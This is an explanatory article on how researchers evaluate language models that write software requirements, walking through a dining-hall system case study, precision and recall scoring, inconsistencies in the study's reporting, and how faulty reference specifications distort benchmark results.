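# Evaluating language models that write software requirements: use cases, business rules and workflows compared with a reference specification

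## Use cases, business rules, workflows and the reference specification

Software requirements are statements of what a piece of software must do, and people normally write them before anyone builds it. Since about 2023, researchers have also asked large language models to write requirements, and have compared the results with requirements that people wrote for the same system. The evaluators choose a system that already has a good human-written specification, called the reference specification. They give the model a short description of the system, called the problem statement, and ask for requirements in a fixed format. Then they check which reference requirements the model produced, which it missed and what it added, and they rate the text for correctness, consistency and ambiguity. Gupta, Gupta and colleagues (2025) ran such a comparison in *LLM-assisted web application functional requirements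 generation*, using software for two student dining halls at an engineering institute in India. They tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek V3, which were all several generations old by December 2026, but the paper's templates are still useful for learning the vocabulary.

### Functional requirements, and why they come before code

The *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the IEEE Computer Society's reference work on software engineering, defines functional requirements as the observable behaviors that software has to provide, meaning policies to enforce and processes to carry out. In a bank's software, a ban on negative balances is a policy, and moving money from one account to another is a process. The guide's test for a functional requirement is whether the customer would still have to state it for a computer with infinite speed and unlimited memory that costs nothing and never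 fails. Response times and the choice of database would not need to be stated for such a computer, so they are nonfunctional. A full software requirements specification (SRS) contains both kinds of requirements, but Gupta and colleagues dealt only with the functional part.

According to SWEBOK's *Chapter 1*, from an earlier edition of the guide, an SRS lets customer and supplier agree on what the product should do and what nobody should expect of it, and people can review that agreement before design begins. One requirement usually leads to many design decisions, each of which leads to many decisions in the code, and any of these can involve several decisions about tests. A missing or wrong requirement can therefore force a great deal of rework later. According to the *SWEBOK Guide V4.0*, the two main requirements problems in real projects are incompleteness (needs that never reach the engineers)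 and ambiguity (statements open to several readings, only one of them right). An SRS remains useful for years because maintainers can run code to find out what it does, but not what it was meant to do, and a defect is a difference between the two.

AI coding agents, which plan, write and test code with little human help, now take written specifications as their instructions, a practice developers call spec-driven development. Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, describes it as writing a "spec" before writing code with AI, so that the spec becomes the source of truth for both the person and the AI. A spec in this sense is a structured text in natural language about the software's behavior, similar to a functional specification. Böckeler distinguishes three levels of the practice. In spec-first work, a developer writes the spec for the current task and may discard it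 afterwards. In spec-anchored work, the team keeps the spec and uses it again when the feature changes. In spec-as-source work, people edit only the spec. Everything she looked at in October 2025 was at least spec-first, but the plan for maintaining the spec was often vague.

Spec-driven development has spread quickly. In *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) collected 470,795 spec files from 73,030 public GitHub repositories and found that 99.7% of the files were first committed in 2025 or later. Nearly all of the 21 practitioners they interviewed had agents draft the specs, and most of those who used the tools rather than built them read the drafts only in part or left the review to other agents. Poor requirements written by a model may therefore not be corrected by an analyst. Agarwal and colleagues warn that when one agent writes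 the spec, the code and the tests, a single misunderstanding can end up in all three. *Bootstrapping Coding Agents* (2026) argues that reviewers should audit the specification instead of every line of code, since an error in the specification recurs each time an agent regenerates the program.

The best evidence on how far flaws in a specification carry over into code concerns missing content. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, had 72 participants build small Python functions with ChatGPT-4o. Code from participants who wrote no specification failed an average of 21.5 of 33 hidden tests. A light template, with fields for the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions, reduced the average only to 19.7. A third group also had to state conditions that must always hold, forbidden behavior, edge cases and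 rules for breaking ties. Their code failed 11.4 tests on average, about half as many as with no specification, though only one of the 24 submissions in this group passed every test.

The effect of loose wording is less clear. In *On the Impact of Requirement Smells in LLM-Based Code Generation*, Villamizar, Fischbach and colleagues (2026) added ambiguities, weak verbs and similar flaws to the requirements for four small games, then had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 program the games. Results mostly got worse as the number of flaws increased. On a dice game, DeepSeek-V3 fell from 88.0% of tests passed to 77.6%. Other games showed no clear trend, and no correlation remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but each correlation used only five data points, so this is weak evidence either way. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (2026) reports that ambiguity consistently worsened results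 on tasks the size of a single function. On this evidence, omissions look like the bigger problem, while ambiguity is probably harmful but its effect is less settled.

### The three forms of requirement

Gupta and colleagues asked the models for functional requirements in the form of use cases, business rules and workflows. All three involve actors, which are roles or other systems that interact with the software. In the dining-hall system, the actors are students, a caretaker and a warden.

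A use case is a step-by-step description of one thing an actor does with the system, including what happens when a step fails. A business rule is a condition or limit that the system must enforce, usually in the form IF, THEN, ELSE. Such rules often belong to the organization and would hold even if its staff worked on paper: SWEBOK gives the example of a university that bars students with unpaid fees from registering for the next semester. A workflow is a sequence of activities and decisions that passes between several actors. The models received a template for each form, with these fields:

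| Form | Fields in the template |
|---|---|
| Use case | ID; name; description; primary and secondary actors; preconditions; main flow, as numbered steps with pointers to any alternate flow or sub-flow; postconditions of the main flow; alternate flows, each with its own steps and postconditions; sub-flows, likewise |
| Business rule | ID; name; description; the rule itself, as IF-THEN-ELSE or WHEN-THEN-ELSE; scope (the use case, actor, workflow or other part to which it applies); exceptions |
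| Workflow | ID; name; description; actors; trigger; preconditions; postconditions; activity flow, a table of activities, decisions and exits that gives each one's name, actor, description and next step; exceptions, each with an ID, a description and handling steps |

Preconditions must be true before a use case starts, and postconditions must be true once it ends. An alternate flow describes what happens when the use case departs from the main flow, such as when a form has a blank field. A sub-flow is a series of steps separated from the main flow.

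The reference specification's use case for a mess rebate, a refund of dining-hall fees for students who go away for some days, is a good example of how the forms fit together. Its one actor is the student, who must have a valid login and be registered for meals. The main flow has eight steps: the student logs in, opens the rebate section, fills in the form, gives a reason, enters the length of the absence and submits the request, then the system acknowledges it and sets its status to "Under Review". Two alternate flows begin at submission. If the form is incomplete, the system shows error messages, and the student completes the fields and resubmits. If the student already has a similar request pending, the system shows a message saying so, and the student changes or cancels the new request. At the end of the main flow, the system has stored the request and notified the caretaker, but the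 student has not yet received the refund.

A business rule specifies what the caretaker should decide, based on the reason for the absence and its length. The rule's scope field names the use case and the caretaker, and its exception field allows the caretaker to exceed the usual limits when the student supplies further documents.

The workflow covers the process from the form to the bill in thirteen activities, two decisions and an exit. At the first decision, the system checks whether the request is valid. If it is not, the system sends the student back to the form. Otherwise, it stores the request and notifies the caretaker, who reviews it and makes the second decision, approving or rejecting it using the criterion in the business rule. If the request is approved, the system calculates the adjustment to the bill. In either case, it tells the student the outcome. The workflow also includes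 an exception for absences longer than the permitted maximum, for which the system limits the refund to that maximum.

The use case therefore provides the start of the workflow, and the rule governs a decision in the middle of it. Some facts appear in more than one text, such as the status "Under Review", which is in both the use case and the workflow. Evaluators can use this overlap to check the texts against each other. If a model's rule said that the caretaker approves refunds and its workflow said that the warden does, each text might look fine alone, but a developer couldn't implement both.

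### Counting against the reference

Evaluators can count items or elements. An item is a whole use case, business rule or workflow, and an element is one part of an item, such as a step, condition, actor or exception. The refund use case is one item, and its eight steps and two preconditions are ten of its elements.

At either level there are three counts to make. A true positive (TP) is in both the model's output and the reference. A false positive (FP) is in the output but not in the reference, and a false negative (FN) is in the reference but not in the output. From these come the usual measures:

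- Precision = TP / (TP + FP)
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- F1 = 2 × (Precision × Recall) / (Precision + Recall)

Precision is the share of the output that is in the reference, and recall the share of the reference that is in the output. With invented numbers, at the level of items:

- The reference has 10 business rules. A model writes 8, and 6 of them match.
- TP = 6, FP = 8 − 6 = 2, FN = 10 − 6 = 4.
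- Precision = 6 / (6 + 2) = 0.75.
- Recall = 6 / (6 + 4) = 0.60.
- F1 = 2 × (0.75 × 0.60) / (0.75 + 0.60) = 0.67.

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low when either one is low. A model that wrote a single correct rule would have a precision of 1.00 and a recall of 0.10. The ordinary average of those is 0.55, which overstates the model's performance, while F1 is 0.18. True negatives are not counted because the number of possible requirements missing from both the model's output and the reference is unlimited.

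Element-level precision and recall apply the same formulas to the elements within matched items. Suppose a reference rule has five elements: two conditions, an approval, a rejection and an exception. The model's version has only the two conditions and the approval. At the item level, this counts as a match. At the element level, precision is 3/3, or 1.00, but recall is 3/5, or 0.60. A model can find every item but omit half the elements in each, or find only a few items but include nearly all their elements, so a recall figure is of little use unless its level is stated.

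The counts also assume that the reference is complete and correct, which it may not be. Gupta and colleagues define a false positive as an unnecessary or incorrect addition, but comparison with the reference shows only that the addition has no counterpart there. A neutral term for such an addition is "unmatched item", since it may be wrong, redundant, or a valid requirement that the human writers never thought of. The counts can also miss omissions, which are things that a complete specification should state but the generated one does not. If neither the generated specification nor the reference covers a student who comes back early, the omission is not counted as a false negative.

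These calculations don't measure the quality of the writing, so evaluators also score correctness, consistency and ambiguity. The scorer can be a person or a model judge, which is a language model that scores another model's output. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Software Engineering* (2025) describes an early case in which Llama 2 (70B) graded requirements on nine characteristics from ISO 29148, the international standard for requirements engineering. *Agent4RE* (2026) compares generated specifications with human ones using word overlap, similarity of meaning, a model judge and human raters.

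### Where the method came from

In one of the first studies of this kind, *Using LLMs in Software Requirements Specifications* (2024), Krishna, Gaur and colleagues had GPT-4 (the September 2023 version) and CodeLlama-34b write an SRS for a university's student-club portal, and compared the results with a human document. They framed this as a comparison with an entry-level engineer, although by their own account software engineering experts had written and reviewed the human text. Four reviewers scored all three documents on a five-point scale without knowing which was which. The human first draft scored best overall when individual requirements were rated, while CodeLlama's document scored highest for completeness and internal consistency. GPT-4's document tied with the human one on completeness, although it had three pages and four use cases and the human document had seven pages and ten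 use cases. *Adapt the Object to the Subject* (2026) cites the study for the finding that these models were comparable to entry-level engineers in completeness and consistency, which is fair as a statement about models from 2023. The tie on completeness also shows a weakness in the method. The reviewers scored their general impression of each document, and nobody matched the models' requirements one by one with the human ones, so the scores could not show which requirements a model had missed. Gupta and colleagues added a matching step a year later.

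## The Mess Management System study

The Mess Management System is the web application for the two student messes, or dining halls, at PDPM IIITDM in Jabalpur, the institute where Gupta and colleagues work. The institute requires all its students to live on campus, according to its *Welcome to The Central Mess*. The system handles registration and deregistration, announcements, food services, billing, menu feedback, rebates and reports for the students, the caretaker and the warden.

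Gupta and colleagues presented the study in June 2025 at EASE, a software engineering conference. It covers only four models and one system, but it carries out each step of such an evaluation on real software, and any similar study would have to deal with most of its weaknesses.

### How the study worked

The reference was the system's existing functional specification, a detailed document with 25 use cases, 10 business rules and 4 workflows. This makes the comparison more realistic than one against a textbook exercise. But the specification records what one institute decided to build, and another team could have specified the same dining halls differently.

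For each form of requirement, the study evaluated how well the models identified the right items and how well they specified them. These are separate abilities. A model might omit the use case for leaving the mess, or it might include it but leave out half the steps. The number of reference items a model found measures identification, while the scores for the text of those items measure specification. Much of the confusion in the paper comes from mixing the two.

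The authors say they chose the four models for their different architectures and training methods. They give the models' knowledge cutoffs as October 2023 for GPT-4o, June 2024 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, July 2024 for DeepSeek V3 and October 2024 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash was a lightweight model that Google had optimized for speed, so a difference between Gemini and Claude in this study is weak evidence of how Google's and Anthropic's best models compare, even those of early 2025.

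After some trial conversations, the authors chose zero-shot prompts, which give instructions but no worked example. They gave all four models the same prompts, with the problem statement and the three templates. The paper reports one set of outputs per model.

Two of the authors then scored the outputs without knowing which model had written which, and two other authors reviewed the scores. The groups discussed their larger disagreements and could revise their scores, and in the end they agreed fairly closely. They used four criteria:

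- Correctness covered grammar, terminology, logical structure and whether statements made sense in context.
- Consistency meant freedom from contradictions, with a penalty for repetition that caused confusion.
- Non-ambiguity meant that a statement had only one reading.
- Completeness came from element-level precision, recall and F1 against the reference.

The raters gave marks from 0 to 10 for the first three. To assess completeness, they also sorted the false positives into redundant details and irrelevant or incorrect ones, and computed a separate precision for each kind. The authors considered irrelevant or incorrect details the more serious problem. That seems right, because spotting a wrong step requires knowledge of the dining halls, while deleting a repeated one does not.

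All these scores cover only the reference items that a model produced, so omitting a use case did not lower the model's marks. A model could leave out a third of the system and still score well on completeness, and GPT-4o came close to doing this.

### What the models found

The table shows how many reference items each model found, followed by how many items it generated in total.

| Model | Use cases (25 in reference) | Business rules (10 in reference) | Workflows (4 in reference) |
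|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 17/17 | 3/10 | 4/8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 19/19 | 5/10 | 4/8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 25/30 | 2/25 | 4/5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25/28 | 3/16 | 3/6 |

The models did best on use cases. Claude and Gemini both found all 25 in the reference, and Claude added five of its own and Gemini three. GPT-4o and DeepSeek added none, but GPT-4o missed eight and DeepSeek missed six. DeepSeek's result is not clearly better than GPT-4o's, because the authors judged some of its omissions to be more significant.

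The models did much worse on business rules. DeepSeek found half of the reference rules, and no other model found more than three. Claude wrote 25 rules, but only two matched the reference. According to the authors, the other 23 were irrelevant or repeated information from other parts of Claude's specification. A rule that repeats a use case isn't necessarily wrong, but an analyst still has to read it, work out that it adds nothing, and keep it consistent with the use case whenever either changes.

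Gupta and colleagues conclude that the models were limited in their ability to write domain-specific rules. Missing information in the problem statement would explain the counts just as well. A business rule often records a local decision, such as the longest absence for which a student can claim a rebate, and a model cannot infer that decision from a description that omits it. The paper does not reproduce the problem statement, so readers cannot tell how much it revealed about the ten rules or which explanation is correct.

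It would also help to know which rules the models found, which the published counts don't show. The four models made 13 matches in total with the ten reference rules, but those matches could cover anywhere from five to ten different rules. If they all fell within the same five, the other five probably couldn't be inferred from the problem statement. If the models found different rules, a team could have recovered most of the reference rules by pooling the output of several models.

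GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude found all four workflows in the reference, and Gemini missed one. With so few workflows in the reference, one miss is weak evidence about Gemini's ability. GPT-4o and DeepSeek each wrote four additional workflows that had no counterpart in the reference, while Claude wrote only one. GPT-4o therefore wrote twice as many workflows as the reference contained, although it wrote too few use cases. The paper does not explain why. GPT-4o may have described as workflows some processes that the human writers had treated as use cases, but checking this would require the outputs.

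Across the three forms, Claude and Gemini each found 31 of the 39 reference items, DeepSeek found 28 and GPT-4o found 24. Claude wrote 60 items and Gemini wrote 50, so an analyst would have had to sort through 29 unmatched items from Claude and 19 from Gemini. These totals count a one-line rule the same as a thirteen-step workflow, so they are only a rough guide to the work involved.

### How each model wrote

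All four models scored high on correctness and non-ambiguity for every form, so those two criteria barely distinguished them. The models also handled references between items correctly, such as a workflow's reference to a use case. They differed in how much they included and how often they repeated themselves.

GPT-4o kept to what the problem statement explicitly contained, and the authors found that it missed typical scenarios as a result. The use cases it did write were fairly complete and had little redundancy. Gemini also tended not to add unrequested details. It identified the use cases accurately, but its compact use cases and workflows omitted information, which lowered their recall.

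Claude spelled out each step and listed more of the alternative paths a process could take, which gave its use cases and workflows high recall. It also repeated itself, which lowered its precision. Its business rules received the lowest consistency marks of the four models, again because of redundancy. The scoring penalized redundancy under both consistency and precision, so Claude lost marks twice for largely the same fault.

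According to the paper, DeepSeek related the dining halls to similar situations and offered more possible options, some of which were irrelevant or wrong for this institute. This may explain why it found the most reference rules, but two other results seem inconsistent with that description. DeepSeek wrote ten rules, the same number as GPT-4o and far fewer than Claude or Gemini, and its use cases were the least complete of the four models' because they left out relevant information.

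Each of these descriptions is based on one set of outputs for one system, which is too little evidence to treat it as a settled trait of the model.

### Useful additions

Some of the models' additions were good. Claude's use case for making an announcement let the sender choose a target group, while in the reference, announcements went to a default group. In other use cases, Claude added an alternate flow for checking a form, notes on the reasons for accepting or rejecting a request, and the timing of the monthly bill calculation. In a workflow, it added a reminder to the caretaker about pending requests. DeepSeek proposed requiring students to request special food at least three days in advance.

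The reminder is probably the best of these, since a student's request can't proceed until the caretaker acts on it. The notice period is more doubtful. Kitchens need some warning, so a notice rule is sensible, but only the institute can decide whether three days is the right number. An analyst should treat DeepSeek's rule as a question for the caretaker rather than a requirement.

Gupta and colleagues ignored helpful additions when they computed the redundancy scores. This was fairer than penalizing useful content, but it made precision depend on the raters' view of what was helpful. The paper gives examples of helpful details but no clear test for identifying them. Most of the examples come from Claude, so the decision may have raised Claude's scores the most. In the table's item counts, a valuable rule that the reference lacked still counted as unmatched.

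### Where the paper disagrees with itself

According to the paper's summary, Claude was more complete and Gemini more precise, but several of the paper's statements about the evidence are inconsistent with each other.

The hardest inconsistency to explain concerns GPT-4o's workflows. The introduction ranks the models' workflows by completeness in the order Claude, GPT-4o, Gemini, DeepSeek, but the results section reports that GPT-4o's workflows had the lowest recall of the four because relevant information was missing. The study uses F1, which combines precision and recall, as its completeness score. Gemini's workflows had the highest precision, so they beat GPT-4o's on both measures, and an F1 calculated from those overall figures must be higher too. The ranking may reflect a penalty for the workflow Gemini missed, or the study may have averaged F1 over individual workflows, which can produce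 a different order. The text doesn't provide enough information to confirm either explanation.

The disagreement about use cases is easier to resolve. In the abstract, Gupta and colleagues credit Claude with the most complete use cases, but in the introduction they credit GPT-4o. Claude probably led on recall and GPT-4o on F1. They remark that Claude could have come first on F1 if they had given redundancy less weight, which supports this reading. Still, it is odd to call GPT-4o's use cases the most complete when it missed eight of the 25. The description is true only of the 17 it wrote, and a team that needed the full list would have been better off with Claude's or Gemini's output.

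For three of the four models, the results for workflows differed from those for use cases, although the abstract describes them as similar. Gemini found every use case but missed a workflow, while GPT-4o and DeepSeek missed use cases but found every workflow.

The introduction lists Claude last for business rules, but Claude has the highest completeness score in the results. The introduction seems to order the models by the number of reference rules they found, while the completeness score covers only the two rules that Claude matched. That is far too few to support a claim about how completely Claude writes rules. The authors also write at one point that Claude generated only two rules, but the table gives 25, so they must mean two that matched. They attribute the three-day notice period to DeepSeek's "Business Rule ID 013", although the table credits DeepSeek with ten rules in total. DeepSeek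 may have skipped some numbers, or the authors may have merged or removed some rules before counting. If they removed any, the counts depend on a step that the paper does not describe.

The claim about Gemini's precision holds for the details inside its workflows but not for business rules, where Claude had the highest precision, again on two rules. Gemini also wrote many unneeded items, as 13 of its 16 rules and half of its workflows had no match in the reference.

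The reference specification is itself inconsistent about rebates. The rule's description joins the conditions with "and", but its logic joins them with "OR", so the caretaker would approve different requests depending on which version they followed. A model that wrote a clear rule using either word would have agreed with either the description or the logic and contradicted the other.

### Missing data and admitted limits

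The original files could resolve most of these problems, but there appears to be no public copy. According to the paper, the problem statement, prompts, reference specification, generated outputs, scores and detailed analysis are all available. However, the entry for them in its reference list gives only a title, "The case study data", and a date, March 2025, with no address. The conference programme links to a preprint but not to any data. The quality scores appear only in bar charts, described mostly with words such as "highest" and "lower". Outsiders therefore can't check whether a different rater would have accepted some of Claude's 23 unmatched rules, or recompute the rankings that conflict.

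The institute publishes code for FusionIIIT, a larger campus system that includes a mess management module. Like the system in the study, FusionIIIT uses Django, a Python web framework. The two may be the same software, but Gupta and colleagues do not say so, and the code would not replace the missing prompts and outputs.

The authors acknowledge that a model's output depends on how the prompt is worded, and that they did not study the effect of different wordings beyond their initial testing. They describe the software as real but small, with few items of each form and workflows of low to moderate complexity, and they caution against generalizing from it. They argue that it still counts as enterprise software because several kinds of user work together in it under an organization's rules, but concede that it is smaller than the systems companies typically use to run their operations. They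 also say that human analysts must refine and finalize whatever the models produce. For future work, they suggest training models further on requirements documents, including examples in the prompt, prompting in several steps, and testing whether the generated requirements lead to good designs, tests and code.

The paper says less about the raters' own position. All four co-wrote it, and the system belongs to their institute. Hiding the models' names guards against favoring a particular model, but not against preferring the way the institute had already specified its software. This matters most for unmatched items, because someone has to decide whether an unfamiliar requirement is wrong or merely different.

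Nobody appears to have repeated the study with 2026 models. The closest later work is *Agent4RE*, published in October 2026, which covers 50 human-written specifications from real software projects. Three software engineers rated the generated documents from 1 to 4, where 2 meant partial agreement with the reference and notable gaps. With prompting alone, GPT-4o scored 1.81, Gemini 3 Flash 1.92, GPT-5 2.13 and GPT-4.1 2.22. The newer models scored only a little higher than GPT-4o, and GPT-5 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-4.1.

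Changing the procedure made a larger difference. In one version of *Agent4RE*, one agent interviews another that plays a stakeholder, a third drafts the specification from the interview, and the system then criticizes and revises the draft. GPT-4o scored 2.82 this way, well above GPT-5 with prompting alone, and GPT-5 scored 3.12. Adding hints from human engineers raised GPT-5 to 3.29, but those engineers had access to the reference specifications, so that gain is hard to interpret. The Mess Management System study used a single round of zero-shot prompting, so it may have understated what its own models could do. The engineers rated whole documents, though, so it is unclear from their scores whether business rules are still the weak point.

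## Choosing a system and preparing its reference specification

Before prompting any model, evaluators have to decide what the reference specification contains and whether it is correct. The choice of system limits what they can learn. Gupta and colleagues had only four reference workflows, so missing one lowered a model's recall by 25 percentage points, while missing one of the 25 use cases lowered it by four. A larger system gives more stable scores. The system should also have an owner who is willing to answer questions, because most specifications raise some.

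### Where references come from

The easiest reference to obtain is a document that already exists, like the one for the Mess Management System. *ReqInOne* (2025), which describes a tool for turning notes and transcripts into an SRS, follows the same approach on a larger scale, using 100 functional and 100 nonfunctional requirements extracted by hand from 22 documents in PURE, a public collection of specifications. Such documents are realistic, but their writers produced them for a project, without evaluation in mind. In the two groups of specifications used for *Agent4RE*, about 16% and 21% of the template's sections were empty. An empty section may mean that nothing applied or that the writers never filled it in.

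An existing document also rarely comes with a suitable problem statement, so somebody has to write one. They often work from the finished specification, and can easily include too many of the requirements that the model is supposed to produce.

A team can instead write a reference for the study. This takes days of an analyst's time, but the team can make sure the problem statement supports every item. The drawback is that the writers' habits become the standard. One team may treat canceling a refund request as a separate use case, while another makes it an alternate flow. If two analysts write the reference independently and compare their versions, they at least learn how much of it is a matter of taste.

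Source code provides a check on both kinds of document. *UCRBench* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 200 Java repositories to find nine suitable projects, then removed documented goals that the code did not support and added functions that the documentation had left out. The resulting references describe what the software does, but they took a lot of work to build and cover only projects with good documentation. A reference based on code also includes bugs as requirements, so if the code calculates refunds wrongly, the reference will contain the same error.

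The record of an expert review can also be a source for the reference specification. *SLR-Eval* (2026) uses public discussions of design proposals for projects such as Linux and Kubernetes. Models drafted 1,709 grading criteria from the discussions, and researchers reviewed each one twice, changing or removing 412. Such a reference reflects expert judgment, but it contains only the points the experts raised, and few organizations keep such detailed records.

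For a small team, the best compromise is probably to use an existing document and check the doubtful items against the running software and with its users.

### The information gap

A model can write only what it finds in the problem statement or works out from general knowledge. If the reference contains a rule that neither supports, the model has to guess.

Refund rules for student dining halls are a good example, because other Indian campuses publish theirs. IIT Madras' *Mess rebate rules* require students to apply three days in advance and to upload a supporting document if they will be away for more than 15 days. IIT Hyderabad's *Mess Rebate Form* (2021) requires 48 hours' notice and an absence of at least five consecutive days. IIT Kanpur's *Mess Rules* set the minimum at three consecutive days, with at least ten days between one refund period and the next. From these rules, a model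 could reasonably predict that the institute in Jabalpur has a minimum absence or a notice period, but it could not predict their lengths.

Benchmarks in other fields have the same problem. Xiao and Cai (2026), in *Follow the Policy, Fail the Benchmark*, audited nine public benchmarks in which models apply written rules to cases. In one tax question, the reference answer depended on a schedule of tax rates that was missing from the model's input. A model may get that question right only because it remembers the rates, or get it wrong even though it could have applied them if they had been provided.

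Xiao and Cai also found that the PolicyGuardBench benchmark contains 279 groups of records with identical inputs but conflicting labels. On its stricter test set, any model that always gives the same answer to the same input must disagree with at least 61 labels. Xiao and Cai could not tell whether some labels are wrong or the inputs omit the detail that decides the case. A reference specification for requirements can similarly limit the highest recall a model can reach, and evaluators can miss this.

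A model may not infer a missing item even when it could. *UML Class Diagram Evaluation and Repair Strategies based on LLMs* (2026) tested how well models identify classes, the kinds of thing that a program represents, from written requirements. The best model, o1-preview from 2024, covered 93.6% of the core classes. But all the models had limited coverage of business entities that the requirements only implied, and of classes for purposes such as access control and logging. A single recall figure would hide this difference. *LLM-Based Discovery of Latent Requirements from Stakeholder Conversations* (2026) evaluates separately how accurately a model extracts the requirements that people stated in interviews and how useful domain experts find the unstated requirements that it then infers.

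### Labeling each item before scoring

Evaluators can apply the same idea to a reference specification by giving every item one of three labels:

- Stated: the problem statement expresses the item. The labeler copies out the sentence that does so.
- Inferable: a competent analyst who knew nothing about this organization would still arrive at the item. The labeler writes down the reasoning.
- Unavailable: another organization could have exactly the same problem statement and a different rule.

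Each element of a rule also needs a label, since one rule can contain stated, inferable and unavailable elements. Suppose the problem statement contains the sentence "Registered students who go away can apply for a refund, which the caretaker reviews." The caretaker's review is stated. The caretaker's power to reject a request is inferable, because a review that always ended in approval would be pointless. The maximum number of days is unavailable, and so is the caretaker's power to exceed it when a student supplies further documents.

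Two people should label the items independently before seeing any model output, because someone who has seen it may label whatever the models missed as unavailable. Disagreements over whether an item is stated or inferable do little harm, but disagreements over whether it is inferable or unavailable change what a model could fairly be expected to find.

The evaluators then report recall for each group. In this invented example, two models each find four of ten business rules:

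| Group | Rules in the reference | Found by model A | Found by model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Inferable | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Unavailable | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 10 | 4 | 4 |

Both models have an overall recall of 0.40, or 0.67 if the unavailable rules are left out. But model A reproduced the stated rules and inferred few others, while model B missed rules that were stated in its input, so an analyst would need to check their drafts for different omissions. In the Mess Management System study, DeepSeek V3's five rules out of ten could be a perfect score or a mediocre one, depending on how many of the other five were unavailable.

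Before running any model, evaluators can add the missing facts to the problem statement. They shouldn't spell out every rule, because that would test only whether the model can fill in a template. If they exclude the unavailable items instead, they should report the number of items before and after, as Xiao and Cai recommend for any exclusion. They should also decide in advance how to score placeholders. A model that writes "up to the maximum set by the institute" should score higher than one that invents 15 days, because it has handled the unavailable number better.

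### A faulty refund rule

The reference can also be wrong, or unclear about what it requires. The refund rule that Gupta and colleagues print as an example has both problems. According to its description, a student needs both a valid reason and a permitted duration, but the condition is a submitted request AND registration AND a valid reason OR a duration within the policy limits. The caretaker approves the request if the condition is true and rejects it otherwise.

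The condition has no brackets, so a developer could read it in two ways, and the description supports a third reading:

- AND before OR: (submitted AND registered AND valid reason) OR within limits. Most programming languages would evaluate the condition this way.
- Either condition: submitted AND registered AND (valid reason OR within limits).
- Both conditions: submitted AND registered AND valid reason AND within limits. This follows the description, with the requirement to be registered carried over from the condition.

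The table shows what the caretaker would do in five cases, assuming that the student has submitted a request.

| Registered? | Valid reason? | Duration | AND before OR | Either condition | Both conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Within limits | Approve | Approve | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Too long | Approve | Approve | Reject |
| Yes | No | Within limits | Approve | Approve | Reject |
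| No | No | Within limits | Approve | Reject | Reject |
| Yes | No | Too long | Reject | Reject | Reject |

Registration, reason and duration can combine in eight ways. The caretaker approves five of them if AND is applied before OR, three if a registered student needs either a valid reason or a short absence, and one if the student needs both. The case people naturally think of first, in which everything is in order, doesn't separate the readings because the caretaker approves it under all three. Two other cases together do: a registered student with a valid reason and an overlong absence, and an unregistered student with a short absence.

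Evaluating AND before OR would give refunds to students who never paid for meals, which nobody at the institute can have intended. It would do little harm in practice, because the use case and the workflow both require registration before the process starts. Once the software has checked registration, evaluating AND before OR gives the same results as the either-condition reading. It is still unclear whether a registered student must meet one condition or both.

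Other parts of the reference contain conflicting clues. If a valid reason were enough, a student who had one would never need the caretaker to override the limits, so the exception for further documents makes more sense if the rule requires both conditions.

The workflow's exception, which cuts an overlong refund to the permitted maximum, instead supports reading the rule as requiring only one of the two conditions. Suppose the maximum is 15 days, and a registered student with a valid reason goes away for 20. If the rule requires both conditions, the caretaker rejects the request, but the workflow's exception would give the student a refund for 15 days. If either condition is enough, there is no conflict, because the caretaker approves the request and the system then shortens the refund.

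However, it creates another problem because the exception does not specify when the system shortens the refund. If the system does this before the caretaker's review, every overlong request reaches the caretaker with a permitted duration, and the reason for the absence no longer matters.

"Policy limits" may refer to a minimum absence, like those at IIT Hyderabad and IIT Kanpur, which would reconcile all of this. The caretaker would then reject absences that were too short, and the system would shorten refunds for those that were too long. That seems the most sensible policy, but nothing in the published example confirms it, and only the institute could say what it meant.

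The trigger listed for the same workflow is the submission of the request, although that is the third activity. A model that chose a more accurate trigger, such as the student opening the refund form, could lose a mark for it.

Evaluators should settle such questions with the system's owner before scoring. If the owner can't be reached, evaluators can accept any defensible reading, or mark the item as unresolved and report results with and without it.

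### What faulty references do to scores

Xiao and Cai measured the effect in RuleArena Tax, a benchmark in which models work out what a taxpayer owes. The program that computed the reference answers lacked the line needed to follow an instruction to enter zero when a subtraction gives a negative result. Correcting this changed 27 of the 300 reference answers. The models' answers stayed the same, but the number accepted rose from 209 to 224 for Haiku 5.5, from 241 to 261 for GPT-6 Luna, and from 195 to 220 for Gemma 4 31B. Haiku's lead over Gemma fell from 14 cases to four.

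Their audit also found a contradiction much like the one between the refund rule and its workflow. OpenExempt, a benchmark on bankruptcy law, includes a debtor with a car worth $8,200. One reference answer says a particular exemption can protect at most $4,450, but in the reference answer to a later task, the same exemption protects the whole car. Conflicts of this kind affected 33 of the 100 records in that later task. Xiao and Cai did not judge which amount was legally correct, because a contradiction shows only that at least one of the answers is wrong.

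Errors in a reference can also cause wrong answers if evaluators give parts of the reference to the model. In an adapted version of the bankruptcy task, Haiku 5.5 answered 50 of 69 questions correctly when given the published intermediate amounts, 68 when given corrected ones and 69 when given none. The other two models' scores differed by at most two answers between the published and corrected amounts. Evaluators who supply the reference use cases and ask a model for the matching workflows run the same risk.

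If evaluators correct only the reference after the models have run, they can rescore the existing outputs. Adding a missing fact to the problem statement changes the models' input, so evaluators then need new outputs.

Disagreement between the models and the reference can help locate errors in the reference. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) flagged questions in cybersecurity benchmarks when at least half of the models chose the same answer and it differed from the reference. Among the flagged questions that were checked, the reference was wrong 23.8% of the time and right 65.4% of the time. So if three models out of four write that the caretaker needs both conditions, the evaluators should reread the rule, but they shouldn't change it just because most of the models disagree with it.

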